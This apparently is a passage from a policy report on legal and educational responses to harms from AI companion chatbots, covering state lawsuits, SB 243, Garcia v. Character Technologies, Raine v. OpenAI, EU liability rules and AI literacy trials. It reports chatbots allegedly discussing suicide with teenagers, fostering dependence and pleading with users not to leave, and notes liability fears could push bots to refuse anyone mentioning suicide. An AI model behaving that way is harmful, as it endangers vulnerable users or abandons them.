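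Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September. The eight American suits are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether their claims are valid. Counting Florida's suit, nine state courts now face similar questions and may answer them differently.

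### Laws built on disclosure and safety protocols

California and New York have written specific duties for companion chatbots, so enforcers there don't have to rely on general principles alone. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. Before letting the chatbot talk to users, they must have a protocol against suicidal and self-harm content that includes referrals to crisis services. They must also publish the details of that protocol.

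SB 243 adds duties towards users the operator knows are minors. By default, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

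From July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. This is a public health tool inside a consumer law, but the referral count is a flawed measure because an app with a poor detector will issue few referrals and may look safer than a competitor that catches most cases.

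The detector described earlier for the invented companion app flags 11,335 people a week, so if the company sent a referral each time, it would report about 589,000 a year. Most would have gone to users flagged by mistake, and many people would be counted more than once. The office would need the detector's error rates to interpret the total.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with referrals to crisis services. At the start of an interaction, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, though they need not do this more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the reminder every three hours. These rules cover adults as well as minors. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so an injured user cannot sue under it.

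### Consumer law in the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices. It also bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect a group that is vulnerable because of age, illness or credulity, authorities judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. The directive therefore addresses teenagers and some mentally ill users more directly than the text of the FTC Act does.

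The Commission's 2021 guidance counts a decision to keep using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as economic behaviour. A national authority could apply the same reasoning to an AI companion that pleads with a user not to log off. So far the clearest AI case concerns accuracy. Italy's competition authority opened proceedings in 2025 against the Chinese company DeepSeek for giving users too little warning that its chatbot could invent facts, and closed them after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The EU's AI Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age to distort people's behaviour in significantly harmful ways.

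The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The public consultation closed in October 2025, and the Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments then have to agree on a text, and companies usually get time to adapt, so the act is unlikely to help companion app users before 2028.

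### Consumers who cannot choose freely

Much of consumer law assumes that people will choose well if companies tell them the truth. That assumption is weaker for children who use companion chatbots, because they often cannot judge long-term risks and did not negotiate the terms. Dependence is a separate problem, because someone may make an informed choice to try an app and find months later that leaving it is painful. Reminding a teenager that the bot is not human does little if they already know that and are attached to it anyway.

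Free products create another gap because there is no price to compare and often nothing to refund, although users may lose sleep, time or privacy. Florida treats the data that users hand over as a form of payment, which would bring free accounts within its law. That solves the legal problem of showing that trade took place, but it doesn't help users work out what they might lose by using the product.

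Supporters of the consumer framing can answer that the legal ban on unfair practices is meant for harms people cannot reasonably avoid. In 2022 the FTC accused Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, of unfairly leaving voice and text chat on by default, exposing children and teenagers to bullying and harassment by strangers. The case suggests that an agency can challenge a harmful design without finding a false advertisement. Epic settled and agreed to change the default, so no court tested the theory.

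A company can argue that parents could have avoided the injury by using its parental controls, so the FTC would have to show that parents didn't know of the danger or couldn't make the controls work. The FTC must also weigh the benefits to users who find comfort in the product. The agency also faces political limits. When it proposed strict rules on television advertising to children in 1978, critics called it a national nanny, and Congress took away its power to make such rules on grounds of unfairness.

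### Applying the tests to the companion app

Suppose the invented app's advertisements call it safe for teenagers. The FTC would ask what the company had tested before making the claim. Assuming, as before, that rates are equal at every age, about 150 minors who use the app show signs of suicidal planning each week. If the company knew this and had never tested how its chatbot responds to such users, it would struggle to defend the word "safe".

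A state that allowed penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, as New Mexico does under the law it used against Meta, could propose counting each minor as one violation. The ceiling for all 100,000 minors would be $500 million, enough to pay for the safer design for 250 years at $2 million a year. No single state would come close to that total, because it can normally count only its own residents. A state with 2% of the users would have 2,000 minors and a ceiling of $10 million.

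Judges can also count violations differently, for example by treating each advertisement as a violation or by leaving out minors whose families never saw one. They usually have discretion over the amount for each violation, and they consider the harm done, the company's good faith and its ability to pay. In 1981 an appeals court upheld a penalty of $1.75 million against Reader's Digest for almost 18 million mailings that broke an FTC order, or about 10 cents each. A California judge was much harsher on Johnson & Johnson in 2020, imposing half the maximum for each of about 275,000 violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was $344 million, which an appeals court later reduced to $302 million.

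For all 100,000 minors, the app's owner would pay less than $10,000 at the Reader's Digest rate and $250 million at half the maximum. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also discourages totals far out of proportion to the wrong. Companies know roughly how courts set penalties, so they settle for much less than the maximum.

If the state won only on deception, the company might comply by deleting the word "safe" and adding a warning, without changing the chatbot. To get the safer design, the state would do better to add an unfairness claim. Its best evidence would then be the randomised trial described earlier. The safer design would mean 300 fewer people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, at a cost of $2 million a year. Those figures would help to show that the current design causes substantial injury and that the money it saves does not justify that injury.

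## When is an AI system a defective product?

Unlike a state suing over deception, a person seeking compensation under product liability law has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. American judges have developed most of this law themselves, and it varies from state to state. Injured people can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

### What plaintiffs claim

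Lawyers usually bring several claims based on the same facts. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous even when it is built as intended. For example, a car model whose fuel tank bursts in low-speed collisions has a defective design, however carefully the factory assembles each car. Failure to warn is liability for not telling users about a product's foreseeable risks. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed what happened, so a parent who never reads warnings may lose.

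Under strict liability, the jury examines the product, and the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Under negligence, the jury decides whether the maker took reasonable care to protect people it could foresee harming. The two overlap in design cases because both usually depend on whether the company could have chosen a safer design. Plaintiffs add negligence claims partly because they don't require a judge to accept that a chatbot is a product.

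### Two tests for a dangerous design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Plaintiffs like this test because jurors can apply it from experience. They can argue, for example, that no parent expects a homework helper to discuss methods of suicide with a child. Companies answer that people have no settled expectations about how software should handle months of intimate conversation. In 1994 California's Supreme Court limited the test to products whose users know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect.

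The risk-utility test compares the danger of a design with the cost of a reasonable safer one. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version in a 1947 negligence case about a barge that broke loose. Under his formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident without it multiplied by the size of the loss. Juries don't usually do this calculation, and they can also consider what users would lose with the safer design, such as convenience or usefulness.

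The same chatbot could be defective in one state and not in another, because states differ on the test for a defect and on who has the burden of proof. In California a plaintiff can use either test, and once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015 and kept the consumer expectations test.

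Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, the company cannot easily argue that this safer alternative design was impossible. It can still argue that self-harm is harder to recognise than a request for song lyrics, and that ending the conversation may be the wrong response to someone in distress.

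### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability developed around physical objects, and courts have generally refused to extend strict liability to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, reasoning that the book was a product but its advice was not. Courts used similar reasoning to dismiss suits that blamed violence on video games and on Dungeons & Dragons.

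Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2022 a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as one, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff said the app had distracted the driver, and the complaint didn't depend on any idea the app expressed. In 2023 two California courts ruled differently on social media. A federal judge considered the platforms' features one by one and accepted that some were similar enough to physical products. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims, on which K.G.M. v. Meta later went to trial.

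Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a trend towards judging individual software features instead of deciding whether all software is a product. A court asks whether the alleged defect resembles something product law already evaluates, such as a default setting or a missing safeguard. This approach suits claims about weak age checks. It is harder to apply to chatbots, because the allegedly harmful words come from the same model whose design is in dispute. A company chooses how to train the model to respond to despair, but doesn't write the specific reply a teenager receives.

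### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had started using Character.AI at 14, mostly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he became withdrawn and gave up basketball. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. At the time, app stores listed the app as suitable for children 12 and over.

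Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start Character Technologies, and in 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal and rehired them. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that Character.AI was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected its output.

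In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also about the app's missing age checks, human mannerisms and lack of any way to filter out indecent material. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims arose from such design defects, but not where they arose from the ideas expressed in it. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That reasoning could turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design, and it is the part of the ruling most open to attack.

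Florida law does not usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had custody or control of that person, and Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no physical custody of Sewell. Conway instead based the company's duty on the rule that someone who creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions against it. The warning claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. Google also stayed in the case because Conway found it plausible that Google knew of the dangers from its own research and had helped by supplying computing services fitted to Character Technologies' needs. Conway dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

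Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but asked why words assembled by a language model count as speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects. Conway replied that the defendants hadn't explained how the two were alike, and said that at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

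Critics focused on this part of the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said the judge got it wrong. The free-speech group FIRE called the analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Eric Goldman's blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, noted that the words "at this stage" left the company free to raise the argument again with more evidence.

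In July 2025, Conway denied the defendants' request for an immediate appeal (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, including the Montoyas of Colorado, whose daughter had died. They did not publish the terms. As a result, no jury decided whether Character.AI was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

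### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

The Raines say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, which would help show that the company could have noticed the danger. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

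OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. Misuse is a weak defence if the company could foresee it, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT. The evidence about his earlier suicidal thoughts is a more serious problem for the Raines. They don't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause of his death, but they must persuade a jury that it was a substantial one.

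More suits followed in November 2025. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin attributes his mental illness and suicide to ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Because the claim is tied to an upgrade, the family can use the earlier version as evidence that a safer design was possible.

In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve cases, including Raine, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Coordination puts suits from different counties before one judge, who can settle shared legal questions and manage the exchange of evidence once for all of them, while each family keeps its own case. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs and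 told them to avoid needless duplication (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

Coverage of that order and later filings gives no trial date. In October 2026 lawyers filed more suits, which they expect to be added to the group, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Two of the new plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. They can testify about what they believed and why, while the families of people who died can only infer this.

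Some cases concern people who never used the chatbot. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide (Fortune, 2025). The son killed himself after killing her, and his estate brought a separate federal suit, which a judge refused to pause in favour of the state case (Courthouse News). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It is even harder to hold the maker responsible when a third person commits the violence.

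### What a successful plaintiff gets

A successful plaintiff can be compensated for medical costs, lost earnings, pain and the loss of a relative. Juries can add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for these, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that they should seldom reach ten times the compensation. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager burned in a Ford Pinto, after hearing evidence that Ford knew the fuel tank was weak and could have fixed it for a few dollars a car. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million.

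Evidence like Ford's usually emerges through discovery, the pre-trial stage when each side must hand over relevant documents. Plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases can ask for test results, staff warnings and the company's reasons for rejecting safer designs. A regulator might never have demanded these documents, and journalists couldn't have. But judges often keep commercially sensitive documents secret, and a settlement can end the process before the public sees much.

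Individual plaintiffs seldom win rules for the whole industry. The court-ordered safeguards the Adams estate wants, for example, would apply only to ChatGPT. Courts are more willing to grant narrow orders. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports on an April 2026 case brought by a woman who said her former partner was using ChatGPT to plan violence. The judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. Verdicts can still influence other companies, because their lawyers and insurers read them.

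### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle whether AI is a product. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about safety, or selling a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. It would cover psychological as well as physical harm. The US attorney general and the states could also sue.

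The bill would stop companies from using their terms of service to waive liability. A business that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Foreign developers would need an agent in the United States on whom plaintiffs could serve legal papers. States could keep stronger protections.

A federal definition would end the preliminary dispute that took up much of Garcia, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that a defect existed and harmed them. Defendants could also still raise the First Amendment argument, which Congress cannot remove by statute. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

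### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

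Liability under the EU's product liability directive is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the product's ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological injury. Grief, or attachment to a chatbot, would probably not qualify without a diagnosis. The directive does not treat information itself as a product, so a European court might still have to decide whether a user's injury came from the software or from its words.

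Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in several ways.

| Situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| The claimant presents a plausible case | The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets |
| The company fails to disclose it | The court presumes the product defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury | The court presumes it defective |
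| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The court presumes it defective |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The court presumes that the defect caused it |
| Proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes whichever of them the claimant could not prove |

The company can rebut every presumption. It can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes this defence. Disclosure matters more in Europe than it would in the United States, because most European courts have nothing as broad as American discovery.

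The presumptions could decide a case about a chatbot. A family could argue that proof is excessively difficult because nobody outside the company can trace a reply to a training decision. The family would still have to show that a causal link was likely, and a claim over an injury with several plausible causes, such as suicide, may fail at that point. It is easier to show that damage is "typical" of a defect when the chatbot gave a wrong drug dose.

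National parliaments have to turn the directive into their own law by the same December date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill a year before the deadline, but governments often miss such deadlines. If a government is late, an injured user generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, and the judge must apply the old national law, interpreting it as consistently with the directive as its wording permits. The start date is also hard to apply to chatbots already in use, because a substantial modification can count as a new product. A new underlying model might therefore bring an old app within the directive, while a small correction would not.

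### The case against relying on lawsuits

Compensation often comes long after the injury. Garcia sued in 2024 and settled 15 months later without a trial. The Raines were still waiting for a trial more than a year after they sued. ChatGPT's model changed several times in that period, so a verdict on GPT-4o may have little bearing on the version that teenagers use now.

Connecting a death to a design choice is also hard. Chat logs are better evidence than plaintiffs have in most product cases, because they record what the chatbot told the user, but they can't show what the user would have done if the replies had been different. Engineers may be unable to explain which part of training produced a harmful reply, although a plaintiff can avoid that problem by challenging a simpler design choice, such as the lack of an automatic cut-off.

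Developers object to the burden of product liability. As Chambers points out, a company can win on the law and still pay for expensive searches of its design records and test results. Large firms can afford that more easily than small ones. Fear of liability could also lead companies to build chatbots that refuse to talk to anyone who mentions suicide, which would protect the company better than the user. The law also differs from state to state, so a developer may not know which design is safe enough until a jury decides.

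Defenders of liability can answer that without it there is often no control at all in the United States, because no federal agency approves companion chatbots before release. A court can act without new legislation or a regulator's budget, and families can afford to sue because some lawyers work for a share of the winnings. Companies have also changed their products while suits were pending. OpenAI published planned improvements to its safeguards on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls a month later. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025. Both companies were also facing bad publicity and an FTC inquiry, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

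This argument is good while there is no regulation, but it is a weaker reason to avoid regulating. Car makers face both safety standards and lawsuits, and a car's failure to meet a standard often helps an injured driver prove a defect.

### The cost test and the companion app

Suppose an expert for an injured user of a hypothetical AI app estimates that a $2 million redesign would prevent four serious injuries a year, each valued at $3 million. The redesign would avoid $12 million of harm a year, six times its cost, so the risk-utility test would favour the plaintiff, though the company's lawyers would dispute the estimate of four injuries.

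| Injuries prevented per year | Harm avoided | Result against a $2 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12 million | Strongly favours the plaintiff |
| 1 | $3 million | Favours the plaintiff |
| 2 in three years | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 in two years | $1.5 million | Favours the company |

The company's trial cannot show how many serious injuries the safer design would prevent, because such injuries are too rare to count in the trial. It would show 300 fewer people a week with signs of suicidal planning, or 15,600 fewer person-weeks a year. Preventing four injuries a year would mean one for every 3,900 of those person-weeks, while the break-even point is one for every 23,400. Nobody knows the true ratio. The safer design might even lead users to stop mentioning their plans without making them safer, in which case it would prevent no injuries.

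The burden of proof could therefore decide the case. In California, once the plaintiff had shown that the design caused the injury, the company would have to justify the design, and the uncertainty would count against it. In a state where the plaintiff must prove that the alternative was reasonable, the same uncertainty would help the company. The company could also argue that the safer app would be less useful. If each of its million users valued what they lost at $10 a year, the total cost would be $12 million, equal to the harm avoided.

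Even the estimate of four might not persuade the company to change the design on its own. If only one victim in ten sued and won, the company would pay about $1.2 million a year in compensation, $800,000 less than the redesign would cost.

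## What does an education framing ask of schools, parents and users?

The education framing covers two complaints. One is that people come to harm because they don't understand AI well enough, so schools should teach them about it. The other is that AI damages learning, as when a student has a chatbot write an essay, so schools should restrict how pupils use it. These complaints can lead to opposite policies, because a ministry will bring chatbots into classrooms if it wants skilled users but may keep them out if it fears for pupils' learning.

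### Policies for teaching people about AI

AI literacy means the knowledge and skill to use AI sensibly and to recognise its errors and risks. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote it in American schools, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025). The order created a White House task force to run a national student competition, the Presidential AI Challenge, and to find partners to produce online lessons. It also gave the education secretary 90 days to tell schools how they could spend federal grants on AI, including AI tutoring, and the secretary issued that guidance in July.

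The order's aims are skills and economic leadership. *AI education*, a government web page, gives the goal as maintaining American "global dominance" in the technology. The order does not address emotional dependence, self-harm or what a chatbot may tell a child. Federal law bars the Department of Education from controlling curricula, so the order works through money and publicity.

The European Union has a binding AI literacy duty, but it mainly concerns employees. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, relaxed that duty when it took effect in July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). National governments had wanted a purely voluntary version. The final text requires companies to make an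 effort but not to achieve a result, which A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls an obligation of means.

Under the new wording, set out in *AI literacy* by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, companies must "take measures to support" the literacy of staff and contractors who operate AI for them, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The regulator warns that a lack of literacy could count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone is hurt. The owner of a companion app can therefore comply by training its own staff, without teaching its teenage customers about AI.

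The main European document on teaching children about AI is a framework for primary and secondary schools that the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched in June 2026. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft, according to the OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026). The framework has four parts, on engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD to prepare learners*).

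Governments don't have to adopt the framework, but it feeds into the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which will assess media and AI literacy for the first time (KI-Campus, *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission*, 2026). Countries care about their PISA results. Such a test can much more easily measure whether pupils spot a wrong answer than whether they can leave an AI companion that has become a burden.

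### What literacy lessons change

Many evaluations of AI teaching measure only what people know or whether they liked the course. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* reviewed 27 studies, 19 of which recorded learners' reactions, such as satisfaction. Knowledge gains can also be narrow. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes small groups of American trainees who improved on end-of-unit quizzes but not on a general test of AI literacy.

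In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts, some of them deliberately vague. Workshop pupils accepted 52% of the vague prompts, compared with 67% in a comparison group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. Questionnaires about pupils' attitudes to AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict this behaviour, which is a reason to evaluate such teaching by observing what pupils do rather than relying on questionnaires.

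The study is small, though, and its analysis covers only 116 of the 162 pupils who began. The timetable decided which classes attended. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to notice when a chatbot is flattering them or to decide not to use one at all, skills that a lonely teenager probably needs more than good prompting.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a game could help people resist persuasion by a chatbot. The study randomly assigned 274 American adults either to play the game, in which they took the role of a language model in training, or to watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that was seeking a charity donation, asking for money for no specific cause, or steering them towards certain hotels. The odds of giving in were 42% lower after the game than after the video, so if half the video group gave in, about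 37% of the players would. The result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers measured it in the same session, so it is not known whether the effect lasted.

Neither study measured harm. No published trial appears to have tested whether AI literacy lessons reduce emotional dependence, delusions or self-harm. Such a trial is feasible because researchers already measure similar outcomes for other lessons. *Digital media balance and mental health* (Guath, Nutley and Thorell, 2026) evaluated five classroom sessions in Sweden with 750 pupils aged 13 to 15 and tracked their psychological distress and problematic social media use, in some cases for a year.

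Lack of knowledge may not be the main problem. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and companion chatbots. Users who knew that the companion was artificial still felt guilt, grief and obligation towards it. People who post about their companions are unlikely to be typical, but the finding counts against lessons that mainly tell teenagers the bot is not a person. Lessons on how apps hold people's attention, or on when to tell an adult about a friend, might do more.

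According to *I am here for you* (2025), parents need teaching too. In that study, adolescents with more distress and weaker relationships seemed more drawn to chatbots that talk like a friend. Parents could at least learn which questions to ask, since even Sewell Setzer's therapist did not know about the app. The study also recommends targeted protections for vulnerable teenagers, so it does not treat literacy as enough.

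### Whether AI damages learning

The evidence on lost learning is much better, because schools and universities already test what students know. The largest study of ordinary, unguided use is *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). It uses 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things on the screen.

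In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. The fall was 27% among college students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. On a related college placement test, there was no such fall when students were supervised in person.

The researchers then tested whether college students remembered the material, using randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of answering correctly to about 53%. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS, and no one assigned students to use AI. Still, it is hard to think of another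 cause that would affect only the problems a chatbot can easily solve, and only when students are unsupervised.

Controlled experiments are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed some of them to use AI. The students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the statistical evidence for the later gap is weaker. Some of the first gain may reflect cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the test. The gains faded for students who had the chatbot write for them and lasted for those who used it to explain things, but students chose how to use it, so these two groups may have differed in other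 ways.

These findings are compatible because students in the experiment worked for about the same time with or without AI, whereas students on ALEKS could move on as soon as they had an answer. A student who learns more per minute with AI can still learn less overall if they spend a third less time.

Researchers report the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 would move an average student ahead of about 58% of the class. Contractor and Reyes estimated an average effect of 0.19 across 14 earlier trials, four of which are in the table.

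| Students | Number | What they could use | Effect on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high schools, maths | 839 | Ordinary GPT-4 | −0.19 |
| | | A version that withheld direct answers | −0.01 |
| Nigerian secondary schools, English | 759 | Practice with a chatbot | +0.24 |
| Sierra Leonean schools, maths | 1,423 | Google's guided tutor in half of lessons | +0.26 |
| University of Nottingham, Esperanto | 572 | Ordinary ChatGPT | +0.04 (not significant) |
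| | | ChatGPT with written advice on learning | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates | 211 | Any AI tool | +0.28, then +0.21 a week later |

The Turkish result suggests that much depends on whether the chatbot gives students the answers. The Nottingham result weakens the case for the literacy approach, because brief advice on using ChatGPT to learn did not help. But another trial in the group, with 95 undergraduates, found a large gain from structured prompting, so better guidance may work.

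AI tools that teachers design for their own classes look promising. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and maths courses. Instructors built what they thought their classes needed, such as tutors that ask questions or simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

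AI tutoring can also match human tutoring in the short term. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,383 people to an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos before a practice version of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos, a gain statistically equivalent to that from expert human tutors. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session. The final test came straight after the tutoring, so the study provides little evidence of how much people remembered later.

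AI tutoring of children has been supervised more closely. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 British secondary pupils in which human tutors checked every AI message before a pupil saw it. Pupils tutored this way solved 66.2% of problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors.

### What schools and ministries can forbid

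Schools control what happens in their classrooms but very little of what pupils do on their phones at home. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban four months later. The ALEKS study suggests why such a ban would do little, since study time fell where students were unsupervised. Supervised exams keep AI out of the test, but they can't make up for what a student failed to learn beforehand. More supervised work in class would address that directly.

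Education authorities have since written narrower rules. In 2023 UNESCO, the UN's education agency, recommended a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI independently in classrooms. China's education ministry told schools in 2025 that primary pupils should not use open-ended AI generators on their own. British exam boards consider it malpractice for students to hand in AI-written text as their own. Ohio required its public school districts to adopt AI policies by July 2026.

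Education departments can also influence AI companies through what schools buy. In January 2025 England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products used in schools, including filters for harmful content and alerts to staff. Companies that want to sell to schools have a reason to comply, but the makers of companion apps that teenagers download at home do not, and the department cannot fine them or recall their products. American school districts that want a technology company to pay for harm to pupils have to sue, as many have done over social media.

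### Who carries the responsibility

Critics say that literacy programmes move responsibility from the company that made a product to the person who uses it. Teaching costs the company nothing and leaves its product unchanged, which helps explain why gambling firms have long favoured messages about playing responsibly. A course could also help the company in court, because its lawyers could argue that a pupil who had taken the course knew the risks. JCOTS recommends legislation aimed at the design features it links to emotional harm, including flattery, human-like mannerisms and weak ways of ending a conversation, although it accepts that little evidence yet proves that these features cause harm across the population.

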